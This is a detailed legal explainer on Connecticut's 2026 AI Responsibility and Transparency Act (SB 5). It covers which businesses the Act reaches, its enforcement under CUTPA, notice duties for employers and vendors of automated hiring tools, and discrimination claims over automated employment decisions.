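# Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act (SB 5): which businesses it covers and how they prepared for October 1, 2026

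## The Act, its start dates and who enforces it

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act is a 2026 state law that regulates several commercial uses of artificial intelligence, including hiring software, paid chatbots and image generators. One part restricts how social media platforms treat minors. Lawyers mostly call it SB 5, after its state Senate bill number, or the CART Act. It was enacted as Public Act 26-15. The official text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has no short title and does not use the name "CART Act", which appears in supporters' material such as Connecticut House Democrats' *SB 5* and in law firms' client notes.

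The Act has 39 sections. More than half concern public bodies and schools. For example, they create an online AI academy and require a study of AI's effect on the state's workforce. Sixteen sections set out the duties of private businesses and the related definitions and penalties.

### How the bill passed

An earlier bill, SB 2 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about lending, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. It passed the Senate but stalled in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto.

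The 2026 bill was narrower, with separate rules for particular products and uses. It went to the legislature's General Law Committee in February and reached the Senate floor on April 21. CT Mirror (2026) reported that some senators objected that the bill was too broad and complicated and could hurt the state's economy. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 after several hours of debate. The House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026).

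The Senate substantially changed the bill on the day of its vote. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), one amendment removed a safe harbor program and added the rules on social media platforms, among other changes. The platform rules matched those in an existing House bill, and another Senate bill had companion chatbot provisions similar to SB 5's. Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* estimates that most states would have needed six bills to cover the same material.

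Lamont signed the Act on May 27, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026). Some law firms give the date as June 2, the date of the public ceremony announced in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026). The difference doesn't change any company's deadline, because the five sections that took effect on passage impose no obligations on businesses.

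### Who the Act covers, and from when

Each part of the Act has its own test for which businesses it covers. Coverage can depend on what a company sells, how it hires, how much computing power it used to train a model, or how many people use its product.

The Act's employment and discrimination sections apply, for example, to a Hartford insurer that ranks job applicants with software but has never built an AI product. Section 26 also applies if the insurer announces a mass layoff, but the rest of the Act probably does not. If a San Francisco company sells a chatbot subscription to Connecticut residents, section 1 covers those sales. Section 2 may also apply, depending on the computing power behind the company's model, and section 15 applies if the product generates images and has more than a million users a month. If the company recruits in Connecticut with ranking software, it also has the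 insurer's duties.

| Sections | Who is covered | Size threshold | Section takes effect | Duty first binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (subscriptions) | Persons doing business in the state who offer AI technology to Connecticut residents for a fee | None | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| 2 (largest models) | Frontier developers doing business in the state | More than 10^26 computing operations; for the internal reporting process, also group revenue above $500 million | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026; reporting process by January 1, 2027 |
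| 4 to 6 (AI companions) | Operators who provide an AI companion for personal use within the state | None | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| 7 to 12 (employment tools) | Deployers and developers of automated employment technology | None | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2027 |
| 13 and 14 (discrimination) | Employers already subject to the state's employment discrimination law | None added by the Act | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
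| 15 (generated media) | Producers of publicly accessible systems that generate images, audio or video | More than one million users a month | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| 26 (layoff notices) | Employers that serve a federal WARN notice on the state Labor Department | None of its own; federal law determines who must give notice | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| 39 (platforms) | Operators of platforms that recommend or rank users' posts as a significant part of the service | None | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2028; first public disclosure by March 1, 2028 |

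A small company cannot assume that its size exempts it from SB 5. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* notes that the Act applies regardless of the thresholds that decide which businesses Connecticut's general privacy statute covers. But Sidley's description of the Act as applicable to all entities doing business in Connecticut is too broad, because Sections 2 and 15 have high thresholds of their own and several other parts do not use "doing business" as a test.

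The last two columns of the table differ most for employment tools. Sections 7 to 12 took effect on October 1, 2026, but they impose no duties for the first year. The notice duties apply only to a deployer who deploys a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and the developer's duty to supply information likewise covers tools deployed in Connecticut from that date. The early date still matters because sections 13 and 14, the discrimination amendments, apply from October 1, 2026 and rely on section 7's definition of automated employment technology. The amendments therefore cover an employer's software a year before the employer has to tell applicants about it.

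Section 39 requires platforms to publish user statistics by March 1, 2028, for "the preceding calendar year" (2027), even though none of the section's other duties are in force that year. Some of the statistics concern parental consents and default settings that the section itself introduces.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

The Act's main definition of artificial intelligence is in section 17, among the provisions on the AI academy. It covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs to meet a stated or implied goal. The outputs, such as content, decisions, predictions and recommendations, must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. A spam filter that learned from labelled messages would fit, because the definition doesn't require a large model or a chatbot.

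The word "infers" limits the definition. Software that applies a formula written by a programmer arguably infers nothing, while a system that learned its rule from data does. The Act does not explain the word, and many commercial products mix the two, so there will be disputes over borderline products.

Sections 1, 4 and 26 use this definition. The other business sections generally do not, so they may cover software that a company does not consider AI. Section 7 covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. A hand-written scoring formula could meet that test. Section 15 applies to technology that generates media by machine learning, and section 2 applies to "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Section 39's test for platforms does not mention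 AI. Section 26 uses the definition but also requires the employer to report layoffs related to "another technological change".

### "Doing business in the state"

The Act covers subscription sellers, frontier developers, and deployers and developers of automated employment technology only if they are persons "doing business in the state", a phrase it does not define. SB 2 had used nearly the same words for its deployers and developers.

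As written, the sections on AI companions, generated media and platforms base coverage on where users are or live, not where the company is located. For the Act to apply, an AI companion must be used within Connecticut, a platform's user must be in the state, and a media generator must be open to Connecticut residents.

The parts that do use the phrase can be read narrowly or broadly. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis describes the sellers in section 1 as "in-state providers", which could suggest companies with a physical presence in Connecticut. But the analysis is a summary by legislative staff, and the enacted wording is broader. The narrow reading would also defeat much of section 1's purpose, which is to inform Connecticut residents who pay for AI products, because many of the best-known sellers are based elsewhere. A company that takes subscription payments from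 Connecticut residents would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

The closest guidance in existing law on whether SB 5 covers out-of-state companies comes from the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), through which the state enforces most of SB 5. CUTPA defines trade and commerce to include advertising, selling and distributing services or property "in this state". The Connecticut General Assembly's published notes on the statute describe a state Appellate Court ruling that a contract for software installed and used entirely outside Connecticut did not meet that definition. The Connecticut Supreme Court later reversed the judgment, so the ruling is weak support. The ruling also concerned software used outside Connecticut, while the unclear cases under SB 5 involve out-of-state companies whose software people use in Connecticut.

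For example, a Texas vendor might sell a screening tool to an Ohio employer, which then uses it to fill a job in Stamford. The employer is recruiting in Connecticut and is very likely doing business there. The Act leaves open whether the vendor is also doing business in Connecticut if it has no customers or staff in the state.

### Who enforces the Act

CUTPA dates from 1973 and prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. A court normally decides whether a practice was unfair by considering whether it offends public policy, whether it is unethical or oppressive, and whether it substantially injures consumers or other businesses. SB 5 removes that inquiry for most of its duties by automatically making each violation an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* gives the Home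 Improvement Act as an earlier example of a state law that does this.

This matters most for employers. Connecticut courts have held that CUTPA does not cover purely internal company matters or activities incidental to a company's main trade. Hiring at an insurer or a hospital looks incidental in that sense, so an employer could have argued that CUTPA did not cover it, but the express provision in Section 12 makes that argument much harder.

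Only the Attorney General, William Tong, can enforce sections 1, 5, 8 to 11 and 15 of the Act. He can ask a court for an injunction or restitution. If the court finds that a violation was wilful, he can also recover a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. Under CUTPA, a violation is wilful if the business knew or should have known that its conduct broke the law, so a company that never read the Act could still violate it wilfully. A business that breaches an injunction faces a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

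The Act does not explain how to count violations. An employer that screened 200 applicants without giving them a required notice could face penalties of up to $1 million if each applicant counted as a separate violation, or up to $5,000 if the whole hiring process counted as one. For violations of the employment rules through the end of 2027, the Attorney General may offer a cure period before suing.

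CUTPA usually allows private lawsuits as well. Under section 42-110g of the Connecticut General Statutes, anyone who has lost money or property through an unfair practice can sue for damages. Courts can add punitive damages and attorneys' fees, and plaintiffs can bring class actions. Under SB 5, however, section 42-110g does not apply to the sections that only the Attorney General can enforce, and those sections create no private right of action. A subscriber who never received the required notice of terms therefore cannot sue over the missing notice, alone or as part of a class. The bar covers only violations of those sections, so if the same seller also lied in its advertising, the subscriber could presumably still sue under CUTPA for the lie.

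Other parts of the Act have different arrangements:

- Section 2 has its own penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which the Attorney General collects through the Superior Court in Hartford.
- Sections 13 and 14 belong to discrimination law, under which individuals can bring complaints.
- Section 26 states no penalty at all.
- Section 6, on minors and AI companions, gives enforcement solely to the Attorney General but omits the sentence that disapplies section 42-110g.
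- Section 39, on platforms, omits that sentence too, and does not reserve enforcement to the Attorney General.

Summaries of the Act differ on how far the bar on private suits extends. For AI companions, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research mentions the bar only for the section 5 rules on safety protocols, claims to be human and notices to users, and not for the section 6 rules on minors. Sidley says the whole Act creates no private right of action. That is hard to reconcile with section 39, which makes violations an unfair trade practice but includes none of the limits on private suits that appear in section 1.

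## Employers that use software in hiring and personnel decisions, and their vendors

Sections 7 to 12 of the Act require employers to tell job applicants and employees about software that helps decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. They also require vendors of this software to give employers the information needed for those notices. The duties start on October 1, 2027.

The term for this software in Section 7 is "automated employment-related decision technology," which most law firms shorten to AEDT. The two main tests are whether the software processes personal data and whether its output is a "substantial factor" in making or materially influencing an employment decision.

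For example, a hypothetical company based in Massachusetts with 30 employees in Connecticut advertises a supervisor's job at its Hartford warehouse and receives 200 applications. Software from an outside vendor ranks them against the job description, and the company's recruiters look only at the top 20.

### Which tools the definition covers

The definition applies only to software that processes personal data. The Act uses the meaning of that term in Connecticut's general privacy statute, which covers information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person but excludes de-identified and publicly available information. The ranking software clearly qualifies because it processes names, job histories and qualifications, while a program that forecasts staffing needs from order volumes does not. Software that searches only public profiles for candidates is harder to classify.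 SB 4, a separate 2026 privacy law, narrowed what counts as publicly available, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026).

The output must also be a substantial factor, which section 7 defines as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of an employment decision about an individual in the state. The law firm Proskauer points out that the Act does not define "meaningfully alters" and tells employers to expect questions about the phrase.

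In the invented case the answer is fairly clear, because the ranking is the only reason the recruiters never look at 180 of the applications. It would be less clear if they read all 200 and saw each score. The scores would probably be a substantial factor if the recruiters nearly always interviewed the highest scorers, but the software would fall outside the definition if their choices bore no relation to the scores. Proskauer therefore advises employers to find out how their staff use a tool in practice, which will matter more than its label.

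Connecticut's final text covers an output only if it actually alters the outcome of an employment decision, so a score that recruiters glance at and disregard is probably outside the Act. The April 2 version of the bill was broader. It covered any output that affected an employment decision and was more than a trivial factor, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Colorado's 2024 AI law also covered systems merely "capable of altering" a decision, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes.

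This wording is hard to apply because an employer has to give notice before making the decision, when nobody knows whether the software will change the outcome for a particular applicant. The employer has to judge the tool by how recruiters generally use it, and the safe course is to notify everyone whose application it scores.

### When a human makes the final decision

A tool can meet the definition even if a human always makes the final decision. The Act covers outputs that "materially influence" a decision as well as those that make it, and lists recommendations among its examples. Sidley also notes that coverage does not depend on whether a human is in the loop, and contrasts this with similar laws in California and Colorado.

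The Workforce Bulletin, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says the Act does not cover programs that simply collect data for decisions by an employer's staff. This is true of an online form that stores applications and passes them on unscored, but the Act would cover a program that also scores them, even if a recruiter then makes every choice.

Giving recruiters the power to overrule the software does not necessarily change the legal position either. K&L Gates recommends that human reviewers understand a tool's limits and keep the authority to question or override it. This may well improve decisions, but if the Massachusetts company's recruiters had full authority to pick someone from outside the top 20 and never used it, the ranking would still determine who gets an interview.

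### Which decisions count

The definition covers decisions to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, to renew their employment, or to select them for training or an apprenticeship. It also covers decisions about the terms, privileges or conditions of their job. Mintz's *Connecticut is the Latest State to Pass AI Legislation Impacting Employers* (2026) points out that New York City's hiring software law covers a narrower range of decisions.

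The April draft also covered decisions to "recruit" and expressly included software that directs job advertisements to targeted groups, but the enacted text omits both. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* still gives targeted advertising as an example of a covered tool, though choosing who sees an advertisement is not clearly a decision to hire.

Ranking applications is different, because leaving 180 people out of consideration amounts to deciding not to hire them. Section 10 requires notice to applicants before the decision, when the company does not yet know whom it will hire. This weakens a possible argument that a decision "to hire" concerns only the person who gets the job.

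The Act excludes decisions that make only nonmaterial changes to someone's tasks, responsibilities, hours or assignments. It also excludes decisions about workplace health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. If the Massachusetts company used a second program to assign its Hartford staff to shifts, the scheduling exclusion would normally apply. *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (Schwartz, 2026) lists scheduling algorithms among the tools that the definition could cover but does not mention this exclusion.

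The exclusion depends on the kind of decision, not the kind of software. If the shift program also gives each worker a reliability score and managers use the score to decide whom to dismiss, the exclusion probably does not cover that use, because a dismissal is not ordinarily a scheduling decision.

An employer could counter that dismissing someone for a low productivity score is a decision made with respect to productivity monitoring, and so is excluded from the Act. The exclusion removes "any such decision" made with respect to scheduling or productivity monitoring, and "such" refers back to the whole list, including discipline and discharge. But this reading would take many of the most serious automated decisions out of the Act. The exclusion would also have a purpose under a narrower reading, because decisions about shifts and monitoring would otherwise count as decisions about conditions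 of employment.

A large cut in hours is harder to classify. If the shift program cuts a worker's hours from 40 a week to 15, the change is clearly material, so the exclusion for nonmaterial changes does not apply, but the exclusion for scheduling still might. The Act does not specify which provision prevails.

### Office software and incidental use

Section 7's definition of automated employment technology excludes ordinary software such as word processors, spreadsheets, databases, calculators and spam filters. The exclusion applies only if the software does not make or materially influence an employment decision. The Act does not cover a spreadsheet that stores applicants' phone numbers, but it probably covers one that uses a formula to score and sort applicants if recruiters follow the order.

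The Act also excludes purely descriptive, diagnostic or statistical information, but again only if nobody relies on it to make or materially influence an employment decision. A chart of average length of service by department would normally be excluded. Seward & Kissel's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law Impacting Employers* suggests the exclusions may have limited practical effect. That seems correct for these two, which mostly restate the definition, since software with no material influence on a decision would not have met it anyway.

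The exclusion for systems whose use is "incidental" to a decision may exempt more tools. It would presumably cover the video-call software recruiters use to interview the top 20, but probably not an add-on that grades the candidates' answers.

### What employers must tell people

A person who does business in Connecticut and puts automated employment technology into use there is a "deployer". The deployer is usually the employer, but the definition is not limited to employers, so a staffing agency that uses ranking software to choose candidates for a client could also be one.

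Section 9 applies to tools intended to interact with applicants or employees. The deployer must ensure that each person who interacts with such a tool receives a plain-language disclosure that they are doing so, unless a reasonable person would find this obvious. The Act does not explain what counts as obvious, and the Workforce Bulletin advises employers to give the disclosure anyway until the state provides guidance.

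The Massachusetts company's ranking software works in the background, so it probably doesn't interact with anyone, but a chatbot that questions applicants about their experience and passes a score to recruiters does interact with them. Schwartz also cites interview platforms that analyse a candidate's voice or facial expressions, and automated schedulers that seem human.

Schedulers are a doubtful example because a program that only books interview slots does not influence who gets the job. It therefore does not meet the definition of automated employment technology, and section 9 does not apply to it. David Stauss and Brianna Dally write on LexBlog that the disclosure duty applies even when the technology is not a substantial factor in an employment decision. That appears to conflict with section 7, which makes being a substantial factor part of the definition.

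Section 10 requires a more detailed written notice, with six items. An employer must give it to the applicant or employee before using a tool's output to make an employment decision, or as a substantial factor in making one. For the Hartford job, the notice might read as follows.

| Required item | What the invented company might write |
|---|---|
| That the employer has deployed automated employment technology | We use automated software to assess applications for this job. |
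| The purpose of the technology and the nature of the decision | The software ranks applicants to help our recruiters decide whom to interview and hire. |
| The technology's trade name | The name under which the vendor sells the product |
| The categories of personal data and how the technology will assess them | The software compares your work history, skills and qualifications with the job description and gives you a score. Recruiters review the 20 applicants with the highest scores. |
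| The sources of the data | Your application form and résumé |
| The employer's contact information | The recruitment team's email address and phone number |

The company has to give all 200 applicants the notice before it relies on the ranking, because relying on it in effect rejects 180 of them. The application form is the obvious place for the notice. The Act does not set a minimum interval between the notice and the decision.

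Employees are harder to notify with a single document. A line in the staff handbook saying the company uses AI in personnel matters would probably not be enough, because the notice must describe the nature of the decision. If the company later used software to help choose a shift leader from its Hartford staff, it would need a notice about that promotion tool.

Under these sections, unsuccessful applicants have no right to anything further, such as how the software ranked them or why. By contrast, Colorado's revised law requires an explanation of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, according to Davis Polk.

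Sections 7 to 12 of the Connecticut Act do not include explanations of adverse decisions, a right to correct data or an appeal with human review, although Moore & Van Allen writes that the Act includes all three. The April draft required an explanation of adverse decisions and a chance to correct some data. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 435* (2026), a different bill included human review and a yearly independent bias audit. The Act does not require an audit.

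### What vendors owe employers

An employer often cannot write the notice alone because it may not know how the software uses an applicant's data. Section 8 therefore requires the developer to give the deployer all the information it needs for the two disclosures. Vendors will have to provide this information before October 1, 2027, for their customers to have notices ready by that date.

Mintz notes that the Act does not specify what a vendor must provide, but the six items in the notice give a fairly good idea. The Massachusetts company already knows which job it is filling and how applicants can contact it, but it needs the vendor to explain which categories of data the software uses, where the data comes from and how the software assesses it.

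An employer does not need bias test results to write either disclosure, so section 8 gives it no right to them. An employer that wants the results, for example because its use of the software is no longer a defense to a discrimination complaint, has to ask for them in its contract with the vendor.

The vendor's duty applies only if the tool was "advertised, marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed" to materially influence employment decisions. Stauss and Dally say this condition matters most for vendors of multipurpose tools.

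Suppose a recruiter at the Massachusetts company pastes the 200 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best 20. The company has used the chatbot in a hiring decision, so it must notify the applicants. If the chatbot's maker never offered it for hiring, the maker doesn't have to give the company any information. The company would then have to explain without the maker's help how the chatbot assesses personal data, which could be difficult. The result might be different if the maker's own staff had set up the chatbot to screen applicants, because "configured" is on the list.

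#### Trade secrets

Section 11 allows vendors and employers to withhold trade secrets and other information that state or federal law protects, but they must notify the person they are withholding it from and give the basis for withholding it. The April draft required this notice only for employees and applicants, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Under the final wording, a vendor that withholds information from an employer must also notify the employer.

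A vendor could reasonably claim that the exact weight its software gives each qualification is a trade secret, but it would be much harder to claim this for the product's trade name or the fact that the software reads résumés.

The Act leaves a gap when a vendor withholds information the employer needs for its own notice. The employer must still tell applicants how the software will assess their data, but it can't disclose details it doesn't have. It is debatable whether the employer is also "withholding" the information. A cautious employer would describe the assessment in general terms and tell applicants that the vendor has kept the details confidential as a trade secret.

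#### Contracts that transfer the notice duties

A vendor can take over the employer's disclosure duties under a binding contract that clearly states which duties it has assumed. For the Hartford job, the vendor might display the written notice on its own application portal. Moore & Van Allen sees such a contract as an option for vendors that would rather contact applicants themselves than share details of their product with employers.

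Lawyers differ on whether the employer is still responsible if the vendor then fails to send the notices. Stauss and Dally say it is, but the better reading is that a clear contract transfers the duty to the vendor. Sections 9 and 10 both begin with an exception for duties a vendor assumes under section 8, and that exception would have little purpose if the employer's duty continued unchanged. An employer still has good reason to check that the notices go out, because a vague contract would leave the duty with the employer. The exception also applies only to contracts with a developer, so an agreement with a reseller that did not build or substantially modify the tool would not transfer the duty.

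#### Employers that modify a tool

An employer can become a developer by changing the software it buys. The definition includes anyone doing business in Connecticut who "intentionally and substantially modifies" automated employment technology. The Act does not specify how much change is substantial.

If the Massachusetts company used a software setting to require a forklift licence, it would probably only be configuring the product as the vendor intended. If it retrained the ranking model on records of its own past hires, the software would rank people by a rule the vendor did not create, which would be hard to describe as a minor change.

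Mintz advises companies to work out whether they are deployers, developers or both. Being both adds little for a company that uses a modified tool only in its own hiring, because the information it would owe as a developer would be owed to itself. If it let a subsidiary use the tool in Connecticut, it would probably owe that information to the subsidiary, which is a separate legal entity. Retraining the tool would also make the original vendor's description inaccurate, so the company would have to write that part of the notice itself.

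### Tools already in use before October 1, 2027

Sections 9 and 10 apply to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and section 7 defines "deploy" as putting the technology into use. Suppose the Massachusetts company installed its ranking software in March 2026 and uses it to fill another Hartford job in November 2027. The company has to notify the November applicants only if "deploy" includes later uses as well as the installation.

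Grace Boudjalis of the consulting firm DCI favors the narrower meaning, writing in *Connecticut's New AI Law* that the notice duties apply to "newly deployed" tools. The law firm Ogletree Deakins instead says employers must give notice before any employment decision they make with the technology from October 1, 2027. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* likewise refers to "uses" of the technology from that date. Others, including Seward & Kissel, repeat the phrase "deployed on or after" and do not discuss older tools.

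The narrower meaning has some support in ordinary English. A company usually puts a product into use once, and the legislature could have written "uses" if it meant every use. Section 8 also refers to technology that "is deployed in the state" on or after the date, which sounds like a single event.

But section 10 links deployment to particular people, because it applies when an employer deploys a tool to generate an output for a decision "concerning an employee or applicant". The Massachusetts company does not deploy the tool for the November applicants until November, whatever it did in March 2026. Section 9 lacks this link to a specific decision, so the argument is somewhat weaker for an old chatbot that interacts with applicants.

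The narrower meaning would also have odd results. Two employers could use the same product on the same day in 2028, and only the one that bought it later would have to tell applicants. The exemption could last for years, but it could also end unexpectedly, because vendors often update their software and the Act does not specify when an update counts as a new deployment.

Official descriptions slightly favor the reading that older tools are covered. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research said the April draft's written notice duty applied to a deployer who "uses" the technology on or after October 1, 2027. The Connecticut Attorney General told employers in September 2026 that they must give notice "when using AI to make a decision". Neither description is strong evidence, because the research office was summarizing a draft and the Attorney General's advisory listed the notice among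 rights that begin on October 1, 2026, a year too early.

The duties probably apply whenever an employer uses an existing tool for a new decision on or after October 1, 2027. An employer that assumes otherwise would avoid adding a few lines to an application form but would risk an enforcement action.

### Employers and applicants outside Connecticut

The Massachusetts company has staff at a Hartford warehouse, so it is almost certainly doing business in Connecticut. The Act covers its hiring only if the company deploys the tool "in the state" and the tool alters the outcome of a decision about "an individual in the state". The disclosures are for "an employee or applicant for employment in the state", which could mean a person who is in Connecticut or one who applies for a job there.

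| Applicant | Person in Connecticut? | Job in Connecticut? | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in New Haven and applies for the Hartford job | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Lives in New Haven and applies to work from home | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Lives in New Haven and applies for a job in the Boston office | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Lives in Rhode Island and applies for the Hartford job | No | Yes | Unclear |

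Stauss and Dally read "an individual in the state" to mean a Connecticut resident. On that reading, the Rhode Island applicant would have no right to a notice. But section 1 of the Act uses the words "resident of this state" to define consumers, and section 7 does not. A Rhode Island resident who already works at the Hartford warehouse is in Connecticut every working day, so the Act probably covers a decision to promote or dismiss that person. It is less certain whether the Act covers a Rhode Island resident who has only applied for a job.

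Law firms also disagree about employers with weaker links to Connecticut. Proskauer says the notice duties apply to employers that do business in the state, have employees there, or accept applications from Connecticut residents. Seward & Kissel says the Act covers only employers that do business in the state and deploy the technology there, and only decisions that affect individuals in Connecticut. It says the Act does not regulate conduct outside the state.

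The difference matters for an Oregon company with no staff or customers in Connecticut that receives an online application from someone in New Haven. Under Proskauer's description, the company would have to give notice. Seward & Kissel's reading fits the text better, because section 7 limits deployers to persons doing business in the state, and receiving one application is unlikely to count as doing business there. Proskauer's reference to employers with Connecticut staff is easier to defend, since employing people in a state is usually good evidence of doing business there.

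If the Oregon company hired the New Haven applicant to work from home, it would have an employee in Connecticut and could owe notices for later decisions about that employee, such as a promotion or dismissal. Moore & Van Allen similarly warns that remote work may bring out-of-state employers under the Act, although the firm refers only to positions located in Connecticut.

Seward & Kissel's view leaves unclear whether the Act covers software that an employer operates from another state. The Massachusetts company's recruiters might work in Boston and the vendor's servers might be in Virginia. If either location decided where the company deploys the software, the company could avoid the Act for its Hartford jobs by moving its recruiters. A court would probably give more weight to where the applicants and jobs are, but the Act contains no such rule.

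Another 2026 Connecticut law, on pay transparency, explicitly covers remote employees in other states who report to supervisors in Connecticut, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Enacts Broad Workforce Legislation Impacting Employer Obligations*. SB 5 has no equivalent provision, and it probably would not cover decisions about a member of the Hartford team who worked from home in Vermont.

### The 60-day cure period

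Before suing over a violation of sections 8 to 11 that occurs on or before December 31, 2027, the Attorney General may send the business a notice of violation, which gives it 60 days to correct the problem. The section that provides for this took effect on October 1, 2026, but employers' disclosure duties do not start until October 1, 2027, so the notice provision covers only violations of those duties that occur in the last 92 days of 2027.

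Whether a cure period is available depends on when the violation occurred, not when the Attorney General sends the notice. If the Massachusetts company failed to notify applicants on December 20, 2027, and received a notice of violation on February 1, 2028, it would have until April 1 to correct the problem. If it made the same mistake on January 2, 2028, the Attorney General could sue without offering a cure period.

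The Attorney General does not have to issue a cure notice, even for violations in 2027. Boudjalis writes that the Attorney General "must" first issue one, and the Workforce Bulletin says that he "will" give employers an opportunity to correct violations, but section 12 uses the word "may." He can issue the notice only if he determines that the violation can be cured, and even then he can choose not to.

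Some violations may be impossible to cure. Section 10 requires notice before the decision, so once the Massachusetts company has filled the Hartford job, a late notice can't satisfy it for the 199 people the company rejected. The Act does not define a cure, so the Attorney General might accept an apology to them and a corrected application form for future jobs, or he might expect the company to reconsider their applications. An employer that plans to wait for a warning cannot be sure of receiving one or of being able to comply with it.

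## Discrimination claims over automated employment decisions

Since October 1, 2026, an employer accused of discrimination in Connecticut cannot defend itself by showing that it used software to make the decision. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested the software for bias. Workers can bring these claims themselves, but only the Attorney General can act when an employer fails to give a required notice.

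### The two new sentences

Connecticut already prohibited employers from refusing to hire, dismissing or otherwise discriminating against people because of traits such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. Section 13 of the Act adds two sentences to that prohibition. Under the first, using automated employment technology "shall not be a defense" against a complaint. The second allows the commission or court to consider evidence of "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts," including their quality, efficacy, recency, scope and results, and the response to them. Section 14 adds similar wording to a separate statute on sexual orientation and civil union status.

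Section 7's definition excludes scheduling decisions, so the first sentence might not apply if a program gave older warehouse workers the worst shifts, but the ordinary ban on discrimination would still apply. The legislature also did not add the sentences to the separate prohibitions on pregnancy and genetic discrimination. These gaps matter only if using software would otherwise be a defense, which it probably would not be.

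### Whether the "no defense" sentence changed the law

The older prohibition had one stated exception, for a "bona fide occupational qualification or need," which is roughly a trait the job requires. It did not exempt decisions made with software.

In February 2026, before the Act passed, Attorney General William Tong published a memorandum on how existing law, including civil rights law, applies to AI (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Sheppard Mullin's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI*, the memorandum explains that discrimination laws apply to automated decisions in the same way as to traditional business practices. A legislative committee's report for the Connecticut General Assembly said an earlier version of SB 5 would "clarify" that discriminatory automated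 decisions are illegal, though the report disclaims any authority on what the legislature intended.

The sentence therefore probably restated the law. It still helps workers, because an employer can no longer spend months arguing the point.

SB 5 does not relieve a worker of proving discrimination. If a program that never sees applicants' ages rejects a 58-year-old, the employer can still argue that her age was not the reason. That argument denies the accusation rather than offering the software as an excuse.

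The April text of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) would have made her case easier because it prohibited using a tool in any manner that "has the effect of" causing an employer to discriminate. The enacted version omits those words, so a worker whose only evidence is unequal results has to rely on existing law about disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking practices that disadvantage one group more than another. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that Tong's memorandum treats automated decisions with an unlawful disparate impact as a source of liability. The state business association, CBIA, similarly warns in *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* that an employer may be responsible if a tool screens out candidates disproportionately and the effect is unlawfully discriminatory.

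### Employment agencies and software vendors

The amended prohibition in section 13 covers acts by an employer or "the employer's agent." Employment agencies fall under a separate prohibition, which the legislature did not amend. A staffing agency whose software kept older people off its lists would have a weak argument that this omission leaves it a defense employers no longer have, because the agency prohibition has the same single exception for genuine job requirements. If the agency was acting as the employer's agent, the worker could also complain against the employer under the amended wording.

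The discrimination statute does not mention software vendors. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf looks more like an agent than one that only licenses a program, but the statute does not make clear whether an agent is liable as well as the employer.

Vendors might also be liable under the ban on aiding discrimination, which applies to "any person." The ban covers those who "aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce" discrimination, which suggests that unknowingly selling a discriminatory product would not be enough. A vendor would be more likely to be liable if its own tests had shown that the product rejected older applicants more often and it had sold the product without telling customers. The Act does not specify how far the ban extends to vendors.

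### How a worker brings a claim

The Act bars private suits over missing notices but not over discrimination, because sections 13 and 14 amend older statutes that already let people complain to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities and later sue.

The April version of the bill would have made an employer's failure to give advance notice a discriminatory practice. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's research office, people could then have complained to the commission about a missing notice. The Senate's amendment removed that provision, so an applicant who received no notice can now complain to the commission about discrimination, but not about the missing notice.

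Suppose a Hartford insurer's screening software rejects the 58-year-old applicant on November 12, 2026. Her claim would proceed as follows:

1. She files a complaint with the commission within 300 days, the limit in Casemine's *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 46a-82*. Her last day is September 8, 2027.
2. The commission can try to settle the complaint, hold a hearing and issue orders, under procedures listed in Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 814c*.
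3. If she prefers to go to court, she needs a release from the commission. She and the insurer can request one jointly at any time. She can request one alone if the complaint is still pending after 180 days, or after an early review of the case, according to Counsel Stack's *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 46a-101* (2026).
4. Once she has the release, she can sue in the state's Superior Court. Justia's *Section 46a-100* (2023) lets her choose the district where the discrimination allegedly occurred, where the insurer does business or where she lives.
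5. She must sue within 90 days of receiving the release, a deadline set out in FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes Title 46A. Human Rights § 46a-101* (2025).

If she files on January 15, 2027, she can ask for a release on her own starting in mid-July. If she receives the release on August 3, she has until November 1 to sue.

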